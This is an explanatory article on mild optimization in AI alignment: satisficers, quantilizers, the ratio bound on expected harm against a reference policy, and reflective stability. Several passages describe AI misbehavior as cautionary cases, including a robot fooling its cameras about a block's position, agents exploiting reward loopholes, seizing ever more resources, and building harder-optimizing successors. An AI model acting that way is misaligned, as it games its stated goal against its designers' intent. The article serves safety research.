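# Formal requirements for a mildly optimizing agent

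## Mild optimization and the requirements set for it

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to score on it. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Designers seldom write down everything they care about, and the harder a capable system optimizes for an incomplete goal, the more likely it is to reach an outcome they would reject. A mildly optimizing agent would pursue the same goal less aggressively, so that the omissions do less damage.

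Much of the early work was done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, around 2015 and 2016. Five requirements for such an agent recur in the literature. Its expected harm should stay within a known multiple of some safe baseline, and this bound should hold even for harms nobody has thought of. The agent should still be useful. It should have no reason to build a stronger optimizer, and it should approve of its own way of deciding. These requirements come from different texts, which sometimes differ in how strict they are, and no single author has set out all five as a canonical list.

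### Painting one car pink

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, illustrated the goal of mild optimization with an example on Arbital, a wiki where he published much of his writing on alignment. In the page *Mild optimization*, a user asks a powerful AI to paint one car pink. A mild agent paints one car and stops. Yudkowsky wants to avoid an agent that fills galaxies with pink cars, or one that keeps working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

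An obvious repair is to cap the goal. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. Let the utility U be 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car now adds nothing. But the agent is never quite certain what its actions will bring about, and for a utility of this shape

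$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] = \Pr(\text{at least one pink car} \mid a).$$

So an agent that maximizes expected utility is maximizing the probability of success, and it prefers a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 to one that succeeds with probability 0.999. Suppose the first coat of paint leaves one chance in a thousand that no car is really pink (a bad batch, a faulty camera), and each further round of inspecting and repainting halves that chance. Ten rounds bring it down to about one in a million. An eleventh round still raises expected utility, and U doesn't include a penalty for the resources used. More generally, according to Arbital, if for every prospect there is a better one that uses one more erg of energy, the agent will use all the energy it can reach.

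The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the same point about paperclips in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes his argument that an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips always gains more from checking the count than from stopping. The guide also lists possible ways to avoid this, such as short time horizons, goals that take few resources to fulfil and limits on energy. These help, since an agent with ten minutes to paint a car cannot keep checking the paint indefinitely. But it will still choose the ten-minute plan most likely to succeed, however strange, and the designers have to specify each added limit correctly.

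One commenter on the guide objected that an instruction such as "make ten paperclips without disturbing the world" has no perverse reading, and that a machine unable to understand the second half could not understand the first either. The guide's answer to this kind of objection is that a capable system may know what its designers meant and still act on the goal they actually gave it.

### Terms and notation

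The *stated utility* U is the goal that designers give the agent, and the *true utility* V is what they actually want. A comment under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* recounts a small real case of the two coming apart. The roboticist Chelsea Finn and her coworkers demonstrated putting a block into a slot, trained a robot to recognize success, and then trained it to produce whatever it would recognize as success. The robot positioned the block so that it looked slotted to the cameras while it was in fact far away. U was high and V was not. (More data, about the position of the robot's joints, apparently fixed it.)

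The *hidden cost* c(a) is the harm an action a does that the stated utility leaves out. Take an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, an example from MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of an article by its researcher Jessica Taylor. If U counts only winnings, a market crash that the agent sets off on the way belongs to c. There is more than one way to put a number on this. The simplest is c(a) = U(a) − V(a), where U never understates the true value. Another measures harm against inaction:

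$$c(a) = \max\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[V(\text{do nothing})] - \mathbb{E}[V(a)]\}.$$

If an action is predicted to produce ten units of value but produces only three, subtracting the actual value from the predicted value gives a cost of seven. Compared with doing nothing, however, the action has no cost if doing nothing is worth zero.

Hidden harms are more worrying because they do not occur at random. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation. When a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, optimizing will often drive the others to extreme values, because those extremes allow a small gain in the variables the objective does count. If people care about one of the variables driven to an extreme, the result can be very bad for them.

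A *maximizer* always takes the option with the highest expected utility. A *satisficer* accepts any option $a$ whose expected utility reaches a set threshold $t$ ($\mathbb{E}[U(a)] \ge t$). In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2009) distinguishes outcomes that are "good enough" because they clear an absolute threshold from those that are "good enough" because they come reasonably close to the best available. The satisficers in the alignment literature use the absolute threshold, which has the practical advantage that an agent can check it without first finding the best option.

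The *reference policy* γ, also called the base distribution, is a probability distribution over actions that is assumed to be acceptably safe. It might weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. Most of the formal work compares γ with P, the agent's own distribution over actions.

Two further terms concern what an agent would do if it could rewrite itself or build a successor. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it approves of keeping its own way of deciding. It is *reflectively stable* if it would not replace that way of deciding or build a successor that decides differently. Arbital's *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, which will approve of building another satisficer but may also approve of building a maximizer. Stability means only that a property lasts, so it is desirable only if the property is. For example, an agent that values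 only paperclips is stable in its goal because it builds only other agents that value paperclips.

Mildness differs from low impact, though the two are easy to confuse. A low-impact agent tries to keep its side effects small, and may try so hard that it freezes everything within reach or alters people's brains so that nobody notices the pink car. A mildly optimizing agent stops searching for better solutions once it has done a job tolerably well, including the job of keeping side effects small.

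### Where the requirements came from

The economist Herbert Simon used the idea of satisficing in 1956 to describe how creatures whose minds are too limited to optimize make decisions. They settle for an answer that is good enough and move on to the next problem. Bostrom later suggested satisficing as a safety measure for AI that can optimize, with designers having the AI satisfice its expected reward.

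Bostrom also acknowledged the flaw. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a satisficer told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, with a threshold of 99.9 percent probability of success. The first plan a clever system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows. That plan meets the threshold, so the satisficer may take it. Satisficing is safe when the system considers easy plans before extreme ones, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it will.

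Taylor's answer was the quantilizer, an agent that draws an action at random from the best fraction q of γ, ranked by U. LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization* dates her first post on its cost guarantee to 28 September 2015, and a full paper followed in 2016 for a workshop at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. Her work is the clearest source for three of the five requirements. She asked that expected cost stay within a fixed multiple of γ's, that this hold without knowledge of the cost, and that the agent achieve as much as possible within that limit. The paper also bears on successors, since MIRI reports that a quantilizer avoids handing its decisions to a maximizer if such delegation is bizarre under γ.

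Yudkowsky's Arbital pages focus mainly on successors. They state the open problem in two parts. The agent must not try so hard that it finds every loophole in a definition of low impact, and its mildness must be reflectively stable, so that it does not approve of building subagents that optimize harder. Neither part refers to a reference policy or a numerical bound.

Arbital's companion page *Other-izing* poses the broader problem of finding a new basic rule of choice, an "other-izer", to add to the existing ones, all of which it finds inadequate. No real agent can maximize, because no computer can work out the expected utility of every possible action. Satisficing is feasible but wasteful. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 that has found a policy worth 0.98 could just as well follow that policy about 97 percent of the time and a worthless one the rest, since 0.97 × 0.98 is still just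 over 0.95. Yudkowsky remarks that people would be disturbed to see an otherwise well-behaved AI do this. The remaining candidate is the *meliorizer*, which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. It can approve of remaining a meliorizer, but it might well count becoming a maximizer as an improvement too. An other-izer should work for agents with limited computation and be at least reflectively consistent, preferably reflectively stable.

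The 2016 research agenda, which Taylor and Yudkowsky wrote with Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, made mild optimization one of eight research areas. Taylor and colleagues wanted formal models of systems that try only as hard as necessary. As rough precedents, they cited limiting a chess program's search depth so that people can enjoy playing against it, and stopping a model's training early to avoid overfitting. They said many AI systems of the time were mild only because they were weak, and would become less mild as they improved. They proposed experiments with Atari-style games containing deliberate bugs, in which a good method would score highly without exploiting the bugs.

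Not everyone thought research should start with formal requirements. A comment under Arbital's list of open problems argues that an AI could learn from human judgments which plans go too far, and that hand-built rules have a poor record against learned ones. On this view, researchers should reserve their effort for whatever learning fails to handle. A reply in the same thread objects that it may be impossible to check in time whether this approach works, because a learned notion of "too far" could pass every test that resembles its training and fail in the one situation that matters. Both sides accept that the question is partly empirical, but the case for formal requirements rests on the possibility that the evidence will arrive too late.

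### The five requirements

1. *Bounded expected harm.* The agent's expected hidden cost is at most a fixed multiple of the reference policy's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\gamma}[c(a)].$$

2. *Robustness to unknown costs.* The same bound holds whatever the hidden cost turns out to be:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\gamma}[c(a)] \quad \text{for every } c \ge 0.$$

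3. *Usefulness.* The agent does better at its stated goal than the reference policy would:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[U(a)] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\gamma}[U(a)].$$

4. *No incentive to create stronger optimizers.* The agent gains nothing, by its own standard of choice, from building or becoming something that optimizes harder than it does.

5. *Reflective consistency.* The agent approves of keeping its own way of deciding. If D is its decision rule and App(D) is the set of rules it would approve for itself or a successor, then $D \in \mathrm{App}(D)$.

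The most important part of the robustness requirement is that it must hold for every c. This amounts to the *ratio bound*, under which no action may be more than 1/q times as likely under P as under γ. Another approach is to give the agent a probability distribution over possible costs and let it maximize on average. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* explains that this adds little confidence because the designers must now specify their uncertainty correctly, which is the same kind of task they were likely to fail at before. The alternative is to require a guarantee that holds even if an adversary picks the worst cost after seeing how the agent behaves.

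Without the usefulness requirement, the harm requirements would be trivial, because an agent that samples from γ meets both with q = 1 and does no better than γ. Taylor's version is stronger than the inequality above, since it requires the highest expected U among all distributions that satisfy the bound. Both versions are stated in terms of U, although the designers care about V, which they cannot compute.

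Nobody has a formula for the fourth requirement, largely because there is no agreed measure of how hard a system optimizes. Taylor and colleagues list a few candidate measures of intelligence and of influence over an environment, but knew of no attempt to use one to limit optimization. It is also unclear what counts as an optimizer. Arbital points out that a thermostat forces one part of the world toward a set temperature. A strict ban on creating optimizers would therefore rule out installing a thermostat.

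The sources set different requirements for reflection. The other-izer page accepts consistency as a fallback, while the list of open problems requires stability, which in the notation above means that every rule in App(D) is as mild as D. Later results do not settle which of these a mild agent can attain. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) sketches conditions under which agents keep their properties through self-modification, but those agents are expected utility maximizers.

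Yudkowsky also wanted an other-izer to have a *mildness parameter*, an adjustable number θ that sets how hard the agent optimizes. He wanted this parameter to be stable, so that building a second AI that optimizes without restraint would never count as a mild way to finish a task, however little effort it took, but building one that is itself θ-mild could count as a θ-mild solution. For the quantilizer, the obvious candidate is q. At q = 1 the quantilizer copies γ, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer over the actions γ allows. Sources disagree about whether the setting would survive into a successor. Arbital holds that a quantilizer would not turn into a maximizer as readily as it would remain a quantilizer, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that it has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

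Whether an agent with limited computation can quantilize also depends on q. A quantilizer can draw a batch of actions from γ, score them and choose at random among the top fraction q, which takes on the order of 1/q draws. For q = 0.01 that is a few hundred evaluations, but for q of one in a billion it is infeasible without a more efficient search. LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

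## Bounding expected harm relative to a reference policy

Designers can limit expected harm, including from harms they have not thought of and so cannot compute, by limiting the ratio of the agent's probability of taking any given action to that of the reference policy γ. The quantilizer is the standard construction for doing this.

### The exact definition

Let U(a) be the expected stated utility of action a in a finite set of actions. A q-quantilizer, with 0 < q ≤ 1, ranks the actions by U and works down from the top until it has covered a share q of γ's probability. It then draws one action from that share, in proportion to γ. The share is measured by probability under γ, not by the number of actions. If γ gives the best action a probability of 0.3, that action fills the whole top tenth, so a 0.1-quantilizer always takes it.

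Usually some action straddles the cut-off, and the formula has to say what happens to it. Let m be the threshold utility, meaning the lowest value u for which γ has probability at most q of drawing an action with U(a) > u. (At q = 1, m is simply the lowest utility of any action.) Let S be γ's probability of drawing an action above m, and T its probability of drawing one exactly at m. The quantilizer's distribution is

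$$P_q(a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\gamma(a)}{q} & \text{if } U(a)>m,\\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma(a)}{q}\cdot\dfrac{q-S}{T} & \text{if } U(a)=m,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } U(a)<m.\end{cases}$$

The actions above the threshold get S/q in total and those at the threshold get (q − S)/q, which together make 1.

Suppose three actions have utilities 9, 5 and 1, and γ takes them with probabilities 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. For q = 0.1, the best action gets probability 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. The middle action straddles the cut-off, so it gets the remaining 0.6, and the worst gets 0.

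Papers differ in how they treat actions tied at the threshold. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to γ, as in the formula above. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) puts them in an arbitrary order instead. The choice affects neither the expected stated utility nor the harm bound.

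### From every possible cost to one ratio

The robust harm requirement, which limits the agent's expected cost to 1/q times that of γ for every c ≥ 0, looks impossible to check. There are infinitely many functions c, and the designers do not know which one is real. Taylor showed that it is equivalent to a condition with no costs in it at all, the ratio bound:

$$P(a)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

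To get from the ratio bound to the cost bound, multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

Multiplying by c(a) preserves the inequality only because c(a) is never negative, so this step fails if hidden effects can also be benefits.

Conversely, suppose the ratio bound fails at some action a\*, so that P(a\*) > γ(a\*)/q. A cost that is 1 on a\* and 0 everywhere else has expected value P(a\*) under the agent and γ(a\*) under the reference policy, so the cost bound fails too. Any agent that satisfies the cost bound for every c therefore satisfies the ratio bound.

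So for 1,000 actions, designers need to check 1,000 inequalities, all involving only quantities they can in principle know. The proof also shows that the agent can't take an action that γ never takes. If γ(a\*) = 0, then P(a\*) must also be 0, because harm from a\* adds nothing to the reference policy's expected harm but could add any amount to the agent's. Under this bound, the agent can still combine luck and selection to do much better than γ usually does.

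The quantilizer satisfies the ratio bound by construction. Above the threshold, the bound holds with equality. At the threshold, the extra factor (q − S)/T is at most 1 because S + T is at least q. Below the threshold, the probability is zero. According to MIRI, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

The batch method for running a quantilizer also keeps the bound. It draws n actions from γ and picks one of the best k uniformly at random. An action a appears in the batch nγ(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so P(a) is at most nγ(a)/k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, P(a) is at most 100γ(a), the same bound as for an exact 0.01-quantilizer. Sampling error lowers the agent's stated utility somewhat but doesn't weaken the harm guarantee.

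The ratio bound also limits the probability of events. Let E be any set of actions, such as all those that would crash the stock market. Setting c to 1 on E and 0 elsewhere gives P(E) ≤ γ(E)/q. If γ imitates people who would cause a crash once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one with probability at most 1 in 10,000. This holds even if nobody knows which actions belong to E.

### The most stated utility the bound allows

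Many agents satisfy the ratio bound, including one that simply copies γ. None of them gets more stated utility than the quantilizer. To see why, let P be any distribution that satisfies the bound for the same q. Both P and $P_q$ sum to 1, so subtracting the constant m from every utility leaves the difference between their expected utilities unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_q}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[U]=\sum_a \bigl(P_q(a)-P(a)\bigr)\bigl(U(a)-m\bigr).$$

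No term in this sum is negative. Above the threshold, the quantilizer gives each action the highest probability the bound allows, so both brackets are zero or positive. Below it, the quantilizer gives each action zero probability, so both brackets are zero or negative, and their product is zero or positive. At the threshold, the second bracket is zero. The quantilizer's expected utility is therefore at least as high as P's.

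Carey uses this to compare the quantilizer with any other strategy. Suppose the designers know only that γ's expected cost is at most k. An adversary can do the most harm to a strategy P by putting the entire cost on the action with the largest ratio P(a)/γ(a), which makes P's expected cost k times that ratio. If the ratio is 1/q, the q-quantilizer has a worst-case expected cost no higher than P's and at least as much stated utility. So for any trade-off a designer wants between stated utility and worst-case expected cost, some quantilizer does at least as well as any other strategy.

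Financial mathematicians had already solved the same optimization problem to measure risk. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average result in the most extreme fraction α of cases, such as the average loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) writes it as a linear program over new weights for the scenarios, where no scenario may get more than 1/α times its original probability. This is the ratio bound with α in place of q. A cautious investor looks for the weights that minimize the average payoff, while a quantilizer looks for the weights that maximize it. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), which applies CVaR to costs, the measure equals the mean at level 1 and tends to the maximum as the level falls to zero. Similarly, a quantilizer copies γ when q is 1 and tends toward the best action γ allows as q falls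 to zero.

### One bad action among a thousand

Suppose there are 1,000 actions, numbered 1 to 1,000, and the reference policy γ takes each with probability 0.001. Each action's stated utility equals its number. One action has a hidden harm of 10,000 and the rest have none. The expected harm under γ is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

With q = 0.01, the agent draws from actions 991 to 1,000 and takes each with probability 0.1, a hundred times its probability under γ. If the bad action is among these ten, the agent's expected harm is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, which equals the bound of 10/0.01. Otherwise, the agent never takes the bad action and causes no harm. A maximizer always takes action 1,000, so it causes harm of 10,000 if that action is the bad one.

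| Agent | Expected stated utility | Expected cost if action 1,000 is the bad one | Expected cost if the bad action is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy γ | 500.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 995.5 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The quantilizer gives up 4.5 points of stated utility compared with the maximizer, and its worst-case expected cost is a tenth as large. The last column shows that when the hidden cost is unrelated to the ranking, all three agents have the same expected cost, so optimizing hard is no more dangerous than copying γ. The bound is useful because hidden costs and stated utility are often related. In the stock-market case, an action that sets off a crash may rank first because the crash brings in large winnings and U leaves out the damage.

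The example also shows that distributions with the same cap on their ratio to γ can differ widely in expected stated utility. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin, samples from γ on heads and acts as a 0.01-quantilizer on tails. Each of the top ten actions now has probability 0.0505, or 50.5 times its probability under γ, and the expected stated utility is 748. A plain quantilizer with q = 1/50.5, or about 0.02, has the same cap and therefore the same guarantee, but its expected stated utility is about 990.6. The coin-tossing agent scores lower because half its draws come from γ, which mostly yields mediocre actions.

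The factor 1/q is an upper bound, and the actual increase in harm may be far smaller. If the reference policy's expected cost is still 10 but is spread so that 500 of the actions each have a cost of 20, a 0.01-quantilizer can incur at most 20, even if all ten of its candidates are among those 500. The bound still permits 1,000. In general, the highest expected cost an agent can incur under the ratio bound is the average cost over the worst fraction q of γ, which is the CVaR of the hidden cost. This average reaches the full 1/q multiple only when all the harm fits inside a fraction q of γ's probability, as it does for rare disasters but not for common nuisances.

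### Why the agent has to randomize

A maximizer fails the bound because it puts all its probability on one action, and any other agent that settles on one action in advance has the same problem. If P(a) = 1, the ratio bound requires γ(a) to be at least q. With 1,000 equally likely actions, q can be no larger than 0.001, so the guarantee at best limits expected harm to 1,000 times that of the reference policy. An adversary who knows the agent's rule can work out which action it will take and assign all the harm to that action.

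One might hope to fix this by rewarding the agent for staying close to γ, with a bonus for choosing actions that are likely under it:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\bigl[\,U(a)+\lambda\log\gamma(a)\,\bigr].$$

In the example, every action has the same probability under γ and therefore gets the same bonus, so the agent still takes action 1,000. When γ is uneven, the bonus pushes the agent toward common actions, but only weakly. An action a hundred times rarer than another gets a bonus only 4.6λ points smaller, because ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and a modest advantage in stated utility makes up for that. The agent still ends on one fixed action, which the adversary can predict.

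The problem worsens as the number of actions grows. If actions form a continuum, such as the exact angle of a robot's joint, and γ spreads its probability smoothly over them, each action has probability zero. Carey points out that any agent that picks one action then has no bound on its expected harm. This includes every method that maximizes a weighted sum of an imitation score and an optimization score. A quantilizer spreads its probability over a range of angles, so its expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of γ.

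An agent that always takes the same action can be safe. If γ takes that action 30 percent of the time, the agent's multiple is only 3.3. The bound rules out always taking an action that γ rarely takes.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states of the world, compares randomizing an agent's choices to shuffling the input of the sorting algorithm Quicksort. Some versions of Quicksort are slow on particular input orders, and an opponent who knows the algorithm can supply those orders. Shuffling the input first makes the algorithm more robust, because even an opponent who knows the method can't predict what it will do on a given run.

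The same paper proves a guarantee for agents that can remain in any state they choose. Suppose that n states have an observed reward of at least δ, and at most b of them are corrupt. In the worst case the corrupt ones are really worth 0 and the others are worth exactly δ. An agent that picks one of the n at random gets an average true reward of at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{b}{n}\right).$$

With δ = 0.9, a thousand such states and ten corrupt ones, this comes to 0.891. An agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may get nothing, since the state that looks best can easily be corrupt. This argument requires a limit on the number of corrupt states, while Taylor's requires a limit on γ's expected cost. In both cases, the agent is safe only because it chooses at random among many options.

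That also explains why the quantilizer measures its top fraction in γ's probability. If a loophole lets action 1,000 in the example score 2,000, the quantilizer still takes it with probability 0.1, because raising the top action's score does not change the ranking. Without the loophole, an agent that instead draws from all actions whose stated utility is within 1 percent of the best looks much like a quantilizer, with eleven candidates, actions 990 to 1,000. With the loophole, action 1,000 is its only candidate, so it takes that action every time.

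Designers who use an incomplete U do not know how its omissions relate to the ranking, and a guarantee against an adversary holds whatever the relation is. It is fair to object that no adversary places the costs in nature, and the table supports this objection for costs that fall at random. The guarantee also requires some caution in situations where the omissions would have been harmless.

### What the bound leaves open

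The bound is relative. It multiplies the reference policy's expected harm by a known number, and if that harm is large, a hundred times as much may be a catastrophe that fully complies with the requirement. Knowing that γ's expected cost is at most k, and taking the hidden cost to be c(a) = U(a) − V(a), the designers get a guarantee about the true utility:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_q}[V]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P_q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}.$$

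In the example, k is 10, so a 0.01-quantilizer has a guaranteed true utility of 995.5 − 1,000 = −4.5, which is worse than the 490.5 guaranteed by copying γ. At q = 0.1, the agent draws from the top hundred actions and scores 950.5 on average. Its expected harm is at most 100, so the guarantee is 850.5. The harm bound holds even when c is unknown, but choosing a sensible q requires an estimate of k, which is the average under γ of a function c that nobody has specified.

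Observing the reference policy may not provide that estimate. Suppose γ has a one-in-a-million chance, at each decision, of taking an action that causes a billion units of harm. This adds 1,000 to its expected harm per decision, and a 0.01-quantilizer may raise that to 100,000. Someone who observes 10,000 of γ's decisions has about a 1 percent chance of seeing that action, and will probably conclude that γ is harmless.

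If people can record the harm, they can replace the relative bound with an absolute one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy π that someone has already optimized and limit it to

$$P(a)\;\propto\;\min\bigl(\pi(a),\ \beta\,\gamma(a)\bigr).$$

The method sets the cap β using losses recorded under the safe policy. It starts with a low β and raises it as long as the estimated risk, including a margin for the next unseen case, stays within a tolerance the user sets. Expected loss is then at most that tolerance plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one data point were different. In one test, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of molecular design. Without the cap, the share of its proposals that broke the task's rules rose above 80 percent. A moderate cap held that share down and slightly improved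 the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

An action's final probability can exceed β times its probability under γ, because the method rescales the probabilities after capping them. Suppose π gives action 1,000 a probability of 0.9001 and every other action 0.0001, and β = 100. The cap cuts action 1,000 to 0.1, and the total falls to 0.1999. Rescaling brings action 1,000 back up to about 0.5, which is 500 times its probability under γ. (A quantilizer would give the freed probability to the next-best actions.) Prinster and colleagues correct for this when they estimate risk, so their guarantee still holds. But it covers only observable losses with a known maximum, which excludes hidden costs in Taylor's sense because nobody is recording them. It also assumes that γ's own risk is already within the tolerance.

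The bound also limits only the average harm, not the worst case. In the example, the 0.01-quantilizer has a one in ten chance of taking the bad action, and when it does, the harm is 10,000, the same as for the maximizer. If people can recover from the harm, it may be right to control the average. The bound is less reassuring when the harm is irreversible. Prinster and colleagues make a similar point about their own guarantee, which shows whether a policy is safe across many cases but is less informative about whether a particular action is safe.

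When a harm is common enough under γ that γ(E) ≥ q, the inequality P(E) ≤ γ(E)/q does not limit it, because no probability exceeds 1. If 2 percent of the actions people take would leak private data, and those actions score best on U, a 0.01-quantilizer leaks private data every time. It still meets the bound on expected harm, since its expected harm is 50 times the reference policy's and the bound allows 100 times. The bound applies to a single draw, so an agent that makes many decisions can reach it on each one.

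## Which unknown costs the harm bound covers

The ratio bound limits expected harm for every hidden cost c, provided that c is never negative. This condition excludes hidden benefits, which ordinary actions may often have. Carey drops the condition and treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks a distribution P over actions, and an adversary who knows P then picks the hidden term from an allowed class. Which agent does best depends on the class, and in one case no agent that departs from γ has any guarantee.

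### The robust reward problem

Carey writes the true utility as V(a) = U(a) + I(a), where the implicit reward I is everything that U leaves out. A negative I(a) is a hidden cost and a positive one is a hidden benefit. The adversary may choose any I in a class $\mathcal{I}$ as long as its average under γ is at least −k. The agent solves

$$\max_{P}\ \min_{I\in\mathcal{I},\ \mathbb{E}_\gamma[I]\ge -k}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[U(a)+I(a)].$$

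The condition on γ expresses an assumption about teachers. People who set a task may leave things out of their instructions, but whatever they leave out must show up in their behavior, so copying them can't go badly wrong on average. Without such a condition the adversary could make every action terrible and the choice of P would not matter. (A goal scored by the worst utility function in a set, as here, is an infrafunction.)

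Suppose first that I is never positive, as in Taylor's original result. The quantilizer then guarantees $\mathbb{E}_{P_q}[U]-k/q$, and with the right q no other strategy guarantees more. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with k = 10, the guarantee is 1000.5 − 500q − 10/q, which peaks at about 859 when q is about 0.14. If k is 500 or more, the best choice is q = 1, which means copying γ. If k is zero, no action γ takes has a hidden cost, so the agent can safely maximize over those actions.

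Carey extends the guarantee to hidden benefits of at most G per action, but the guarantee then drops by a further G(1 − q)/q. At q = 0.01, that is 99 units for each unit of G. The guarantee drops because benefits on some actions let the adversary add harm to others while keeping γ's average at −k, and the quantilizer may pick only the harmful ones.

If instead no action can lose more than L, and gains have no limit, maximizing can be the best strategy. The maximizer guarantees max U − L, and copying γ guarantees $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[U]-k$. Carey's proof shows that no other strategy beats the better of these two. The proof splits any strategy P into a share λ of γ and a remainder that never takes some action a′. The adversary assigns a loss of L to every action the remainder takes and a benefit to a′ large enough to keep γ's average at −k. P then scores at most a weighted average of the two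 guarantees.

In the example, let L be 100. The adversary can give 999 actions a hidden loss of 100 and action 1 a hidden benefit of 89,900, so that γ averages −10. A quantilizer never takes action 1, so it suffers the full loss of 100, as the maximizer does, and its stated utility is lower than the maximizer's.

| Agent | Guaranteed V if I is never positive | Guaranteed V if losses stop at 100 and gains have no limit | Guaranteed V if I has no limit either way |
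|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of γ | 490.5 | 490.5 | 490.5 |
| 0.14-quantilizer | 859 | 830.5 | none |
| Maximizer | −9,000 | 900 | none |

A low cap on losses is realistic for an agent that can only spend from an account holding £100. But in the example, copying γ has a better guarantee than maximizing once the cap exceeds 509.5, and any realistic cap for a system that can cause a disaster would be far higher.

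### Hidden benefits and butterfly effects

If the values of I are unbounded in both directions, only an exact copy of γ has a guarantee. Any other P gives some action more probability than γ does and another action less. The adversary can put a large harm on the first action and a large benefit on the second, balanced so that γ's average stays the same. The agent then gets more of the harm and less of the benefit than γ would, and the adversary can scale both up without limit.

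Suppose half of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000,000. These average zero under γ, so even k = 0 accurately describes the reference policy. But a 0.5-quantilizer that happens to keep the harmful half would lose an average of 1,000,000, and an agent that draws from the harmful half just 51 percent of the time would lose an average of 20,000.

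The quantilizer still satisfies the harm bound. Counting only the harms, γ's expected cost is 500,000 and the quantilizer's is 1,000,000, which is the maximum allowed when q = 0.5. The agent has lost the benefits that previously canceled the harms, and the bound does not preserve those benefits.

Taylor worried that real actions might be like this because of butterfly effects, in which a trivial act sets off a long chain of consequences. Most ordinary actions might turn out very good or very bad, and a superintelligent system might be able to predict which. The expected harm of ordinary behavior would then be enormous, and only an equally enormous expected benefit would offset it. A quantilizer could keep most of the harm without the benefit. Taylor left open how much this matters in practice.

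The quantilizer's expected hidden effect depends on whether the ranking by U is related to the sign of the hidden effects. If the two are unrelated, the top half holds about as many good actions as bad ones, and the expected hidden effect is zero, the same as γ's. But some stated utilities would rank the bad ones higher. For example, a trading agent whose U counts only its own winnings will tend to rank an action higher if the action takes money from other people.

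Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, discuss the Heaven or Hell problem, a similar obstacle for agents that learn by trial and error. One of two actions has an unlimited benefit and the other an unlimited harm, and the agent can only guess which is which.

Carey's experiments suggest that these guarantees don't predict ordinary performance well. In a pinball game, the hidden term I was a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, so it was never positive and the quantilizer had a guarantee. Quantilizers still did somewhat worse than plain imitation. In a hopping task with no such limit on I, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, and neither game contained an adversary.

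### Limiting the size of the error

A guarantee is possible with errors of both signs if the designers can limit their size. One way is to bound the average absolute error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\gamma}\bigl[\,|U(a)-V(a)|\,\bigr]\le k.$$

Hidden benefits now count against the adversary's budget, so an adversary trying to cause harm never includes any, and the problem reduces to the case where I is never positive. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, notes that under this bound the best distribution is always a quantilizer. The assumption is much stronger, as the butterfly example shows, where the average error is zero but the average absolute error is 1,000,000. If designers set k correctly in that example, the guarantee would still be valid but too weak to be useful.

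Another way is to assume that U and V are correlated under γ. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let the adversary choose any true reward with a given correlation r > 0 to the stated one and a fixed mean and spread. They work with sequences of states and actions, but the result carries over to a single decision. Let Ũ be U rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under γ, and let σ be the standard deviation of V under γ. If the agent takes only actions that γ sometimes takes, then

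$$\mathbb{E}_P[V]-\mathbb{E}_\gamma[V]\ \ge\ \sigma\left(r\,\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde U]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(P\,\|\,\gamma)-\mathbb{E}_P[\tilde U]^2}\right).$$

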